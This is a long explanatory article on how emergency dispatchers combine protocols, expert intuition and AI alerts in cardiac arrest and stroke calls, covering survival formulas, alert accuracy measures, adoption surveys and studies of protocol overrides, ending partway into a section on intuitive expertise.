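# AI advice in emergency dispatch and other protocol-driven decisions made in seconds

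## How an emergency call is handled and where AI now comes in

An emergency dispatcher answers a call, judges how urgent it is and sends help. Larger centres often split the job between a call-taker, who talks to the caller, and a radio dispatcher, who talks to the ambulances, but "dispatcher" commonly covers both. In *Celebrating the Professionals Who Answer the Call*, Roth (2026), the US assistant secretary of commerce for communications, put the American total at more than 240 million emergency calls a year, or seven or eight every second.

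Dispatchers make their main decisions within a minute or two, by telephone, about a patient they cannot see. Most have a protocol on the screen, a script of questions and rules that turns the caller's answers into a priority and a set of instructions, and they also draw on their own experience. In a growing number of centres, AI software now processes the call too, and may show the dispatcher an alert, a score or a suggested question while the caller is still talking. Whether that helps the patient depends partly on how good the software is and partly on what the dispatcher does when its output conflicts with the protocol or their own judgement.

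### From the ring to the first compression

In an invented but ordinary case, a man collapses in his kitchen and his wife dials 911. The network routes her call to the centre that covers her location, and a dispatcher answers after ten seconds. The usual US standard is for centres to answer 90 percent of emergency calls within 15 seconds.

The dispatcher asks for the address first, so that an ambulance can still come if the line drops. This takes perhaps 15 seconds, or longer if the caller is panicking. The dispatcher then asks an open question about what happened, and the caller might say, "My husband's fallen down, he won't answer me." At around 40 seconds the dispatcher asks whether he is awake and whether he is breathing normally, the two questions that nearly every cardiac arrest protocol relies on.

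He isn't awake, and his wife describes his breathing as "sort of snoring". In the first minutes after the heart stops, many people gasp by reflex, which doctors call agonal breathing, and a frightened relative can easily mistake it for normal breathing. If the dispatcher accepts "snoring" as breathing, the call goes down the path for an unconscious patient and nobody starts CPR. If the dispatcher realises that he is gasping, the call has reached recognition, the moment when the dispatcher identifies the condition. The American Heart Association's targets for a well-run centre are a median of under 90 seconds from the call to recognition and under 150 seconds to the first chest compression.

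Sending the ambulance usually overlaps with all this. In many centres a vehicle sets off based on the address and the words "won't answer me", and the dispatcher upgrades the response once more is known. Computer-aided dispatch software shows which crews are free and close, and a person, often the radio dispatcher, assigns one.

Meanwhile the first dispatcher stays on the line and tells the wife to put the phone on speaker, get her husband flat on his back on the floor, and kneel beside him. She is told to put the heel of one hand on the middle of his chest, with the other hand on top, and push hard and fast, 100 to 120 times a minute, while the dispatcher counts aloud to keep the rhythm. The protocol supplies the wording, but the wife decides whether to follow the instructions, and some callers can't or won't. The crew arrives after roughly seven minutes in an American town, and often takes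 twice as long in the countryside. Until then he has no other medical care.

### What a minute costs

The American Heart Association teaches that the chance of surviving cardiac arrest falls by 7 to 10 percent for every minute without CPR and a defibrillator, the device that shocks the heart back into rhythm. With bystander CPR, the fall is closer to 3 to 4 percent a minute. These figures, usually read as percentage points, describe the patients with the best prospects, those whose hearts are still in a rhythm that a shock can correct. Only about one in ten Americans whom ambulance crews treat for cardiac arrest outside hospital survives, so the average patient's chance is too low to fall by 10 points every minute.

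An older formula is more useful for dispatch because it separates the delays. Mickey Eisenberg's group in King County, Washington, published it in 1993, after fitting it to collapses that somebody had witnessed and in which the heart had a shockable rhythm:

survival (%) = 67 − 2.3 × minutes to CPR − 1.1 × minutes to defibrillation − 2.1 × minutes to advanced care

Suppose the crew reaches our patient with a defibrillator 9 minutes after the collapse and begins advanced care, such as drugs, at 11. If his wife starts compressions at 3 minutes, the formula gives him a 27 percent chance of survival. If nobody starts them until the crew arrives, his chance is 13 percent, even though the ambulance is just as fast.

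A dispatcher who gets compressions started one minute earlier therefore raises the chance of survival by 2.3 percentage points, or about one more survivor in every 43 such patients. The popular figure is much larger because it combines the delay to CPR with the delay to the shock, and a dispatcher mostly controls the delay to CPR. The formula also comes from observational data, and patients who get early CPR may differ in other ways from those who don't. Still, saving one more patient in 43 by starting CPR a minute earlier is a large benefit by medical standards.

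### Two senses of time pressure

People use "time pressure" to mean either that delay harms the patient or that the dispatcher has to act on a judgement without time to check it.

Delay does harm in a suspected stroke because brain tissue dies for as long as a clot blocks the blood supply, but a dispatcher still has plenty of time to check the symptoms. Doctors can generally give the standard clot-dissolving drug up to four and a half hours after symptoms begin. A dispatcher who spends 20 seconds asking whether the patient can lift both arms has used about a tenth of one percent of that time.

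A dispatcher may also have to act quickly when the caller can wait for help. For example, a hiker with a broken ankle calls from a trail on a phone that is about to die. She is cold and sore, but an extra ten minutes' wait would do her no lasting harm. The dispatcher can't call her back, so he or she has only one chance to get her location right.

Cardiac arrest combines the two. Asking questions for another twenty seconds lowers survival by between one and three percentage points, depending on which of the figures above one uses. The dispatcher has to decide before there is time for the checks that would settle the matter, such as replaying the first half-minute of the call or getting a colleague to listen. The dispatcher is also talking, typing and listening at once, so even reading an alert takes attention away from the caller.

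The two situations call for different remedies when the advice comes from AI. When delay is harmful but checking is possible, the dispatcher can weigh the harm of the delay against the chance that a check will change the decision. When no check is possible, the dispatcher can only trust the advice or not, so someone should have worked out beforehand how much trust it deserves.

### Three sources of judgement

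At the moment when the wife says "sort of snoring", a dispatcher in a modern centre may have three things to go on.

The protocol prescribes the question about breathing and assigns a priority to each answer, but someone still has to decide which answer a caller's "sort of snoring" counts as.

Expert intuition is fast judgement that comes from recognising a familiar pattern, without comparing options. A dispatcher who has heard fifty callers describe agonal breathing may recognise it before the next caller finishes the sentence, and might struggle to explain how.

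AI advice is any output of a trained model that the decision maker sees. It might be a box that appears on the screen 50 seconds into the call and reads "possible cardiac arrest", or just a summary of the call so far.

These sources are not fully independent. Developers commonly train dispatch models on recordings of past calls, which dispatchers handled by following protocols, so a model can miss what the protocols and the dispatchers missed. Companies are also starting to combine protocols and AI in one tool. APCO International, an American professional body that publishes dispatch protocols, agreed in June 2026 to put them into CommsCoach ASSIST, an AI assistant made by GovWorx. APCO International's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Communications* presents the deal as a way to help dispatchers follow the protocol more closely. A dispatcher using such a tool may not know whether a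 suggested question came from the protocol or the model.

### How to tell whether an alert is any good

Research on AI alerts often uses three measures that are easy to confuse. Suppose a centre runs an AI system on 200 calls, 20 of which turn out to be cardiac arrests.

| | AI flags the call | AI does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrest | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Something else | 9 | 171 | 180 |
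| Total | 25 | 175 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, here 16 of 20, or 80 percent. Specificity is the share of other cases that it leaves unflagged, here 171 of 180, or 95 percent. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that turn out to be true, here 16 of 25, or 64 percent.

Patients have most reason to care about sensitivity, but dispatchers experience the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, on every shift. In real centres, far fewer than one in ten calls is a cardiac arrest, and that alone lowers the positive predictive value, even for a system with the same sensitivity and specificity.

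None of the three measures shows what the AI adds to a competent dispatcher. Suppose the dispatcher, working alone, recognises 15 of the 20 arrests. If the AI's 16 include all of those 15, it has found one extra patient. If they include all five that the dispatcher missed, it has found five extra patients. The sensitivity is 80 percent in both cases. A correct alert that appears ten seconds after the dispatcher has recognised the arrest also counts as a success in the table, although it does not help the patient.

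### How far AI has reached dispatch centres

In the most recent American figure, from December 2026, Carey (2026) reported in *Survey* that 42 percent of 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI. The figure is based on answers from 740 emergency communications professionals to the "State of AI in Public Safety" survey. Carey's report ran on the trade sites EMS1 and FireRescue1, which belong to Lexipol Media Group.

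The 42 percent figure is hard to interpret because "evaluating" could mean a serious trial or only that a manager watched a sales demonstration. The headline counts centres, but the answers came from 740 individuals, who can represent at most 740 centres. For comparison, the emergency communications company Intrado reports having moved nearly 3,500 centres to an internet-based system.

Respondents also thought that AI should start with the routine work of transcribing calls, handling non-emergency calls and translating. They broadly agreed, as Carey also reported, that it will never replace human public safety workers. These opinions don't show how centres actually use AI.

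Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response* describes a 2025 survey of 1,379 emergency centre staff. Among those who already had AI, one in four used it for real-time transcription and 19 percent for translation. Only 10 percent were piloting automated triage (sorting calls by urgency) or virtual assistants. Another group, 42 percent of centres, were not using AI yet but were interested in it. Asked what would most lighten their workload, 55 percent of staff named translation and 49 percent named automated triage.

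Vendors give higher numbers. Intrado (2026), which sells to these centres, reports that nearly half of 911 professionals already use AI, but this figure counts individual users rather than centres that have installed AI on the emergency line. Intrado also holds that no AI system has the authority to send crews or close an incident without explicit human authorisation.

Much of the push for AI comes from the strain on staff. NENA's *Third Annual "Pulse of 9-1-1" Report Now Available* (2025) reported that burnout had overtaken staffing shortages as the top concern and that openness to AI was growing. NENA, the main US association of 911 professionals, produced the report with Carbyne, which sells emergency call systems. Many centres are still short of people, and Iowa Public Radio's *How AI is lifting the burden on emergency call centers* (2026) reported that some now hand non-emergency calls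 to AI. Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) describes one of the newer cases, a phased rollout with multilingual support at Westcomm Regional Dispatch.

In *AI-Driven Transformation in 9-1-1 Operations* (2025), the US telecommunications agency NTIA credited AI tools with cutting non-emergency call volume by up to 40 percent at Jeffcom 911 and by 36 percent on average in Monterey County. NTIA drew on a symposium, four site visits and 14 interviews with 911 leaders, which are useful for finding promising cases but poor for estimating what a typical centre would gain.

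These routine uses also affect emergency decisions. Software that answers the non-emergency line has to recognise when a caller with a "bit of indigestion" is having a heart attack, and pass the call to a person. A transcript that turns "not breathing" into "now breathing" is in effect bad advice, even though nobody designed it as advice. Some centres send the output to someone other than the call-taker. Hamilton County 911 in Tennessee, for example, uses keyword detection to alert supervisors to critical incidents so that they can monitor the call live, according to an infographic by the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2025).

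The Seattle Fire Department has gone further than most, using AI on live 911 medical calls since 2023. According to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026), a city technology officer warned the department in 2019 that such use posed equity risks and recommended, among other things, a plan to share details with the public. Her recommendations seem to have had little effect. Her memo raised possible bias over accents, disabilities and race, according to FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026), and experts now want the department to suspend the system until it completes a public evaluation.

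Overall figures for the measures above could hide the problem she worries about. A system could flag 80 percent of cardiac arrests overall while flagging 85 percent for callers whose speech resembles its training recordings and 55 percent for the rest. A centre would find this gap only if it broke its results down by group.

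## Dispatch protocols: what the script decides and what it leaves open

Every dispatch protocol fixes some of the dispatcher's decisions in advance and leaves the rest to judgement. AI advice matters mostly for the decisions left to judgement, so it helps to know how many there are, and this differs a good deal between countries.

### Scripts, lists and rule-based software

The Medical Priority Dispatch System, or MPDS, leaves the least to the dispatcher. Jeff Clawson, an American emergency doctor, released it in 1979. Barrus and Murray (2026), in *The Dispatch Labs*, report that agencies in 61 countries now use it or its sister protocols for fire, police and nurse triage. They write for the International Academies of Emergency Dispatch, which maintains the protocols. The dispatcher reads each question from the screen as worded and selects one of the listed answers. ProQA software then matches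 the answers to a code. Each code has a level, from OMEGA for the mildest problems through ALPHA, BRAVO, CHARLIE and DELTA to ECHO for patients who may be dying. The script leaves each agency to decide which crews and vehicles to send for each code.

Norway gives its dispatchers a list of criteria instead. The Norwegian Index has a start page, 40 cards for different symptoms and eight further cards, according to *Frequent callers contacting the Norwegian national emergency medical number 113*. The dispatchers, who are nurses and ambulance workers, question the caller, open the card that seems to fit and look for a matching criterion. That criterion determines whether the call is "acute" (an ambulance with lights and sirens), "urgent" or "regular". The index is a PDF, as Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls*. *Diagnoses and mortality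 among prehospital emergency patients calling 112 with unclear problems* describes a similar Danish index, with 37 main criteria and one more for an "unclear problem". Norway developed its index from the scripted MPDS, and Sweden then adapted Norway's, according to *The potential of new prediction models for emergency medical dispatch prioritisation*.

Several Swedish regions use an in-between system called MBS, after the Swedish for "medical decision support". Roos (2024), in *Sammanfattning*, a memo on who counts as its legal manufacturer, writes that the regions built it themselves and it began as an Excel file. It is now a database of medical conditions and their recommended priorities, displayed in the dispatch software. *A validation of machine learning-based risk scores in the prehospital setting* describes how nurses at the Uppsala centre used the regional system. They first looked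 for immediate threats to life, such as cardiac arrest, and then recorded the main complaint. That brought up a set of questions whose answers either set the priority or opened a further complaint.

Roos stresses that MBS only shows the choices the dispatcher has made and produces no overall assessment, so he thinks EU medical device law very probably does not cover it. The software logs every choice, so a reviewer can later see how a nurse reached a priority.

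All of these systems depend on a person to choose the answer or the criterion, and calls about cardiac arrest tend to go wrong at that step.

### "He's breathing funny"

Suppose a woman calls to say that her father has collapsed and "is breathing funny". His heart has stopped, and the breathing she sees is agonal.

A dispatcher using a script starts with fixed prompts. *Predictors of recognition of out of hospital cardiac arrest* lists those that an English ambulance service used in version 12.1 of MPDS: what is the problem, tell me exactly what happened; is he conscious; is he breathing? If the caller answers no to the last two questions, the dispatcher assigns the cardiac arrest code, which brings the highest level of response. The daughter says no, he isn't conscious. Asked about breathing, she says "Yes, but it's funny", and the dispatcher has to match that to one of the options on the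 screen. If the dispatcher enters "yes", later questions may still lead to the right code, but they take time, and the daughter will be describing the same gasps again.

According to *Barriers to recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest during emergency medical calls*, a Copenhagen dispatcher using the Danish Index would open with "How can I help you?" and then assess consciousness and breathing. This looser format could save the father, because a nurse who hears "funny" can ask what the breathing looks like, or whether there are long gaps between breaths, without waiting for a prompt. But "breathing difficulties" is a heading in the index, and the daughter has all but said it, so the nurse might pursue that first and he could die. *Features of Emergency Medical System calls*, a systematic review, cites research showing that dispatchers recognized cardiac arrest later when they pursued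 the caller's main complaint before asking about consciousness and breathing.

Juul Grabmayr, Dicker and colleagues (2024), in *Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, reviewed 62 studies for the international committee that assesses resuscitation research. The most commonly reported barrier to recognition was agonal breathing, which occurred in 30 to 60 percent of arrests. Callers described it as gasping, snoring or weak breathing, and dispatchers, too, often mistook it for normal breathing. In one Norwegian study, dispatchers with the same criteria list understood "normal breathing" differently. Seizure-like jerking, which comes up in 4 to 12 percent of arrest calls, misleads in much the same way.

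Patients who gasp are also more likely to survive, so the calls that protocols handle worst include many of the patients whom early compressions could save.

Protocol writers have tried to fix this by changing which answers count. *Implementation of a dispatch-instruction protocol for cardiopulmonary resuscitation* describes a revised protocol in Nara, Japan, that told dispatchers to treat an unresponsive patient as a cardiac arrest if the caller described the breathing as absent, weak, snoring or abnormal, or couldn't describe it at all. A caller who said the breathing was "funny" would meet that test. Juul Grabmayr and colleagues put the sensitivity of a protocol with these categories at 93 percent and its specificity at 50 percent, which means it would also have counted half of the unresponsive patients who were not in cardiac arrest as arrests.

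In an American analysis of 679 unconscious patients, dispatchers would have recognised 90 percent of cardiac arrests by asking about both consciousness and breathing. Asking about consciousness alone would have caught all of them, but it would also have tripled the number of other patients who got a cardiac arrest response. Chest compressions seldom do serious harm to a person whose heart is beating, so many false alarms may be worth accepting, but they use crews that other calls may need.

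### How often protocols catch cardiac arrest

Dispatchers recognise about 79 percent of cardiac arrests, according to a 2021 systematic review that Juul Grabmayr and colleagues cite. Rates ranged from 46 to 98 percent across studies, so the rate at any particular centre may be far from the average.

The type of protocol seems to explain little of that range. A comparison of 240 arrests in Richmond, Virginia, which used MPDS, and Oslo, which used a criteria list, found similar recognition, and misread agonal breathing was the commonest reason for a miss in both cities. Studies of what happened when centres introduced or changed a protocol give a more mixed picture. These are some of the ones in the review by Juul Grabmayr and colleagues:

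| Country | What the study looked at | Patients | Recognition of cardiac arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Training dispatchers to use an existing criteria list on every call | 417 | Rose from 82 to 93 percent |
| Taiwan | Criteria-style protocol with extensive training, where there had been none | 1,426 | Rose from 55 to 69 percent |
| United States | Counting breaths aloud, with the phone held near the patient's mouth | 962 | Rose from 72 to 81 percent |
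| Belgium | New criteria-style protocol | 600 | No change |
| Czech Republic | Criteria-style protocol against no protocol | 323 | No difference |
| Finland | Criteria-style protocol | 776 | The protocol was a hindrance |

The Danish result is the most telling because the centre already had the list and dispatchers weren't using it much. Training them to follow it raised recognition by 11 points. *Features of Emergency Medical System calls* also names poor adherence as one of the main reasons for missed arrests, and singles out calls in which nobody asked about breathing.

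Comparing calls where the dispatcher followed the protocol with calls where they didn't can mislead, because a calm caller standing next to the patient makes it easier both to ask every question and to recognise a cardiac arrest. None of the studies that Juul Grabmayr and colleagues found randomised dispatchers or centres to different types of protocol. Of the 26 protocol studies, 20 reported only the share of arrests that dispatchers caught, not how many other patients they wrongly flagged, so a centre that treated every call as a cardiac arrest would score 100 percent.

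### Stroke and the less obvious emergencies

Stroke is harder to recognise by telephone, and the best recent data on what happens to patients come from Bergen, Norway. Iversen and colleagues followed 1,164 people who had strokes in 2018 and 2019. The dispatch centre was the first to assess 831 of them. For 669 of these patients, the call came within 24 hours of the first symptoms and an ambulance went out with acute priority, which the researchers defined as the best course. The other 162 did not meet both conditions.

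Among patients whose stroke came from a blocked vessel, 44 percent of the best-course group received clot-dissolving drugs, compared with 14 percent of the others. Dispatch does not explain the whole difference, because the 162 patients outside the best-course group include people who called more than a day after their symptoms began, too late for the drug whatever the dispatcher did. The 162 also had milder strokes on average, and 29 percent of them had none of the classic signs (a drooping face, a weak arm, slurred or lost speech), compared with 16 percent of the best-course group. Trouble with speech was the only factor clearly linked with the best course, and a dispatcher may be able to hear it, at least when the patient makes the call.

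The dispatchers had suspected a stroke in 71 of the 162. A protocol can also get the urgency right with the wrong diagnosis. Of the 669, 103 got their fast ambulance although nobody had suspected a stroke, because something else about the call was alarming enough.

Dispatchers' sensitivity for stroke is 63.4 percent when researchers go by the criterion code alone and 76.8 percent when they also read the dispatchers' notes. So in some calls the dispatcher suspected a stroke and wrote it down, but chose a code that did not show it. Iversen and colleagues think AI could help with the missed cases and have trained a model on Bergen calls.

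False alarms are the more common problem. Iversen and colleagues cite a positive predictive value of 16 percent for stroke at the Oslo centre, so about five in six suspected strokes were something else.

MPDS has a separate stroke tool, in which the dispatcher asks the caller to have the patient smile, raise both arms and repeat a phrase. Barrus and Murray give its sensitivity as 86.4 percent and its specificity as 26.6 percent, and report 87.2 and 36.7 percent from a later study in Texas. They present this as a success, which is fair for sensitivity, but the tool also flagged roughly three in four of the patients without a stroke in the earlier study and nearly two in three in the later one. These percentages aren't comparable with the Norwegian ones, since dispatchers use the tool only when they already have some reason to suspect a stroke.

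Across all kinds of calls, dispatchers and crews often disagree about urgency. In Finland, *Differences between the dispatch priority assessments of emergency medical dispatchers* compared dispatcher and crew assessments on 6,416 ambulance dispatches and found that they agreed in 72 percent. Agreement was 92 percent for cardiac arrest and 12 percent for "unspecific symptoms". Dispatchers sent an urgent ambulance to 250 suspected strokes, and crews judged only 65 of those patients to be urgent. Of the 56 suspected strokes that dispatchers rated non-urgent, crews upgraded two. Dispatch errors usually follow this pattern of many unnecessary urgent dispatches and few dangerous delays, and protocol writers mostly intend it.

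A study by Nicoletta and colleagues reported that MPDS sent too many urgent responses. Scott, Clawson and colleagues (2025), in *Lumping disparate emergency dispatch priority levels together creates an assumption error*, objected that the study had treated three different priority levels as one "urgent" category. They have a point about the method, though they work for the academy that maintains MPDS.

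Dispatch protocols sometimes rate serious calls as minor. *Dispatch Categories as Indicators of Out of Hospital Time Critical Interventions* (2024) tested which MPDS categories of call could safely wait when an agency is short of ambulances. The levels generally matched patients' needs, but 7 of the 32 protocols at ALPHA level, which is meant for minor problems, met the criteria for "unsafe to hold".

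*A comparison of two emergency medical dispatch protocols with respect to accuracy* reports on a Swedish simulation in which 53 dispatchers handled 1,293 calls from actors working from real cases. The dispatchers chose the right priority in 54 percent of calls with the country's existing index and in 48 percent with a newer prototype. With the prototype, they recognized 54.0 percent of the highest-priority cases, compared with 82.6 percent with the index, but they also sent fewer patients a needlessly urgent response.

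### Why centres want scripts, and what dispatchers hold against them

Supporters of scripts mainly argue for consistency. Miko (2021), in *The Use of Guidelines Is A Dispatch Placebo*, cites a University of Sheffield study of two British centres. Dispatchers with a script complied with the mandatory and vital questions 95.2 percent of the time, compared with 40.3 percent for those with guidelines. Miko concludes that a mandatory question in a guideline system is optional in practice. However, the study measured compliance, not whether dispatchers sorted patients correctly. An experienced nurse may skip a question because the caller has just answered it.

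Dispatchers who use MPDS often like it for cardiac arrest. In interviews for *If you miss that first step in the chain of survival*, one said it gave callers "a level playing field", since help didn't depend on who picked up. Another found arrests the easiest calls to manage because the protocol works and dispatchers can follow it word for word.

A script also makes it easier to train people and check their work. A centre can hire staff with no medical background, certify them on the protocol and mark their recorded calls against the wording. Some evidence suggests that protocols in general can substitute for medical education. One study covered 930 cardiac arrests in Sweden and Denmark, both of which used criteria lists. Dispatchers in the two countries recognised arrests about equally well, although 53 percent of the Swedish dispatchers had no medical background and all of the Danish ones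 did. The script also offers legal cover, and Priority Dispatch (2019), which sells MPDS, advertises "lowered liability".

Discretion can produce large differences even among trained staff. Dispatchers in Denmark's capital region can alert volunteers near the patient when a cardiac arrest call comes in. *Study reveals major differences in emergency dispatch of community first responders* (Hildebrandt, 2026) reports that they did so in only 57 percent of eligible cases. The region has since changed the system to make it more consistent.

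The most common complaint about protocols is that they are slow. Firehouse's *Fire Dispatch*, which otherwise favours protocols, criticises agencies for making dispatchers ask every question in order even when the caller has already given the answer, because callers conclude that nobody is listening. *The new Red 1 ambulance response time definition* describes how one English ambulance service dealt with the delay. Its dispatchers first chose one of 60 broad categories, which showed whether to send a vehicle at once, and only then started the full set of questions. If the full set pointed to something more serious, that result took precedence.

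Callers whose problem fits no category are harder to accommodate. The Danish Index has an "unclear problem" category for them, but a script has to use the nearest match, which can be badly wrong. In *Green vs. Yellow*, a column in the academy's own journal, Braunschweiger gives the example of a patient with a mild headache who says he has a condition that makes him lose consciousness quickly when a headache comes on. A mild headache codes as ALPHA, but Braunschweiger thinks the patient needs a CHARLIE response, two levels higher.

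### When the dispatcher overrules the script

MPDS lets the dispatcher override the script for that patient. When the dispatcher has entered enough answers, ProQA highlights the matching code in green. Other codes may appear in yellow, and the dispatcher can choose one to override the script to a higher level. Braunschweiger says that dispatchers should have to record their reason and that reviewers should then look at the call. He also reports that when he asks trainees whether their agency allows overrides, the answer is "invariably" no. That is consistent with guidance from ASTM, an American standards body, which rules out dispatchers modifying a protocol based on their own experience as responders.

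Some research supports agencies that forbid overrides. In a 2007 study cited by Braunschweiger, Clawson and four colleagues examined a year of calls to the London Ambulance Service to see whether patients whom dispatchers had upgraded were sicker than those left at the level the software had assigned. They judged severity by whether the patient was in cardiac arrest and whether the crew drove to hospital with lights and sirens. If the dispatchers had been noticing something the script missed, both should have been more common among the upgraded patients.

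Calls that dispatchers upgraded were not clearly more likely to end in a lights-and-sirens journey. For calls upgraded from CHARLIE to DELTA, the odds of such a journey were 0.89 times those of calls left at CHARLIE (95 percent confidence interval 0.34 to 2.33). For upgrades from DELTA to ECHO, the odds ratio was 1.17 (interval 0 to 7.12). Clawson and his colleagues concluded that dispatchers cannot accurately perceive when a patient needs more than the script indicates.

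The numbers do not support a conclusion that strong. An interval from 0.34 to 2.33 is compatible with dispatchers' upgrades either lowering or doubling the odds of finding a seriously ill patient. For cardiac arrest, the odds ratio was 0 with an upper limit of 41, because one group contained no cases. There were too few overrides to settle the question. The study also came from the protocol's inventor, and it covered only upgrades, so it does not show whether dispatchers can spot a call that the script has rated too high.

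Override counts may miss much of the judgement dispatchers use. If a caller says the patient is breathing "funny" and the dispatcher hears gasping and enters "not breathing", the call gets the higher code without an override. With a criteria list there is usually nothing to override, because the dispatcher makes the decision by choosing the criterion.

Adding medical expertise to the call has not clearly improved dispatch decisions. *A registry-based observational study comparing emergency calls assessed by emergency medical dispatchers* covered 25,025 Swedish calls from 2015. A nurse supported the dispatcher in 1,302 of them. Judged by the ambulance crew's first assessment, the nurse-supported calls got too low a priority 32.0 percent of the time, compared with 22.9 percent for dispatchers working alone. Dispatchers probably bring in a nurse for the difficult calls, which would bias the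 comparison against the nurses, and measuring that bias would take a trial.

*Dispatchers impression plus Medical Priority Dispatch System reduced dispatch centre times* (Weiser, van Tulder and colleagues, 2013), a cluster-randomised trial, did find a benefit from dispatchers' impressions. Combining the impression with MPDS, as a "pre-alert", shortened the time that cardiac arrest calls spent in the dispatch centre. The trial measured speed, whereas Clawson's group measured whether the dispatcher was right, so both results can hold. An impression that is no better than the script at choosing the final priority may still be good enough to get an ambulance moving while the dispatcher asks the remaining questions.

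## Expert intuition under time pressure

A dispatcher who sends an ambulance on a first impression is relying on expert intuition, and psychologists have argued for decades about when to trust such judgements. The more favourable view comes from naturalistic decision-making, the study of how experienced people decide in real settings, where time is short, information is incomplete and mistakes can be fatal. Its researchers mostly observe and interview professionals, because laboratories can't easily reproduce these conditions. The field grew out of a study of fire commanders and took shape at a meeting in 1989, after the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* had shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake.

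### How fire commanders decide

*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) reports on interviews with 26 fire commanders in the American Midwest. The psychologist Gary Klein led the study, and the US Army paid for it. The commanders averaged 23 years in the job, and all had at least 12. They described 32 incidents that had tested them, from start to finish. The interviewers then rebuilt the timeline of each incident and identified 156 points where the commander could have acted differently. At each point, they asked what options had come to mind and how the commander had picked one.

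At 127 of the 156 decision points, the commanders recognised the situation as a familiar type and did what that type called for, without considering other options. Klein's team had defined a decision as the selection of one option from two or more and expected to hear about hard choices, but the commanders compared options side by side at fewer than 12 percent of the points. Almost half of those comparisons came from one fire at an oil pumping station, which burned for a week, was unlike anything the local crews had seen, and left them time to consult each other for hours. The commanders estimated that 132 of the 156 decisions took under a minute.

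These figures depend on memory and on a lot of inference. Four of the incidents were more than five years old, and nobody formally checked whether two coders would classify the same decision the same way. When a commander could not think of an alternative, the interviewer sometimes suggested one, and the moment then counted as a decision point, which probably inflates the share of decisions made without comparison. On the other hand, the team picked difficult incidents and asked about deliberate comparison first, which gave it a fair chance to show up. A bigger limitation for dispatch is that the study did not score whether the decisions were right, so it is evidence of how experts decide quickly but provides little evidence of how often they should.

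### The recognition-primed decision model

Klein's team developed the recognition-primed decision model from the interviews. "Primed" means that recognising a situation also brings a workable action to mind.

The process starts with cues. At a fire in a plastics factory, one commander aimed his hoses at the apparent source and watched the smoke, which should have turned whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. When it didn't, he concluded the fire was further inside. His crew then reported that part of the roof felt spongy. Because any roof can feel spongy to a beginner, he went up to feel it himself, then ordered everyone off.

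The cues match a prototype, a general pattern built up from many similar fires, and with it come expectancies about what should happen next. When events don't match those expectancies, the mismatch is a warning. One officer led a crew into a burning house and sprayed what seemed to be the fire at the back. The water had less effect than it should have, and the house became intensely hot and very quiet. He had no idea what was going on, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The real fire had been in the basement. He credited a sixth sense, but Klein's team thought he had reacted because heat, sound and water had stopped going together in the way he was used to.

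Recognising the situation also determines the goal. A commander who found flames climbing the laundry chute of an apartment building first set out to extinguish them from above. When he saw smoke coming from the eaves at the front, he realised the fire had crossed the top floor, and his main goal became getting people out.

The commander then thinks of the most typical action first and, if there is time, tests it by mental simulation, which means imagining it step by step. After one car crash, firefighters were shouting for the hydraulic cutters, the standard way to free a trapped driver, but their commander had noticed that the crash had severed the roof supports. He spent a few seconds picturing his crew pushing the roof off and lifting the driver out, ran through it at least once more, and gave the order, and the plan worked.

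If the imagined action fails, the commander changes it or moves on to the next. Considering one option at a time is fast, but it misses any option that doesn't come to mind. A commander called to a semi-conscious woman dangling from a highway sign considered two standard rescue harnesses in turn and rejected both, because they fasten from the front and she was lying face down. He then tried to think of another way to use the second harness, gave up, and settled on a belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders. This took less than a minute. But the belt was too big for her, and she slipped through it, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. He realised only afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists.

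The model fits dispatch quite well. When a woman whose husband has collapsed in the kitchen says he is "sort of snoring", an experienced dispatcher may recognize the collapse, unresponsiveness and noise as a cardiac arrest and expect long gaps between breaths. The dispatcher's goal then changes from finding out what is wrong to getting her to start chest compressions. If he had collapsed in bed, the dispatcher would also have to picture how she could get him to the floor.

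Klein's team also explain why a rule isn't enough on its own. "If the firefighters are in danger, remove them" is a good rule, but it's useless to somebody who can't recognize the danger. "If the patient is not breathing normally, start CPR" has the same weakness.

### When intuition deserves trust

Klein later worked with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, one of the best-known sceptics about intuition. Kahneman's tradition, heuristics and biases, studies the mental shortcuts people use and the predictable errors that follow. Kahneman and Klein's 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, traces the scepticism partly to Kahneman's time in the Israeli army, where he interviewed candidates for officer training. He felt sure he could tell who would do well, and he still felt sure after results from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless.

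In a 1970 experiment by Lewis Goldberg, 29 clinicians judged from personality test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg built a formula for each clinician that copied how that person had weighted the scores. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they copied. The formulas' only advantage was that they treated the same scores the same way every time. A later review of 136 comparisons, mostly in psychology and medicine, found that formulas did better than professionals in 63, about equally well in 65 and worse in 8.

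Klein and Kahneman agreed on what separates cases like Klein's firefighters from cases like Kahneman's interviewers. Skilled intuition needs a regular environment, where signs a person can notice are reliably connected to what happens next. It also needs long practice with quick, clear feedback. A burning building gives signs before it collapses, and commanders see many fires. Stock prices give almost no usable signs, so a trader's hunches about a share are unreliable however experienced the trader is. An environment can be uncertain and still regular enough. Poker players lose many hands that they played well, but they can learn which bets are good.

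People can even learn the wrong lesson from practice. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease and made his own predictions come true.

Kahneman and Klein make two other points that matter for dispatchers. First, confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because a hunch based on real skill feels the same as one based on a misleading shortcut. Second, a professional can be expert at one part of a job but not another, and may not notice where that expertise ends. They call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm.

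### Do dispatchers work in a regular environment?

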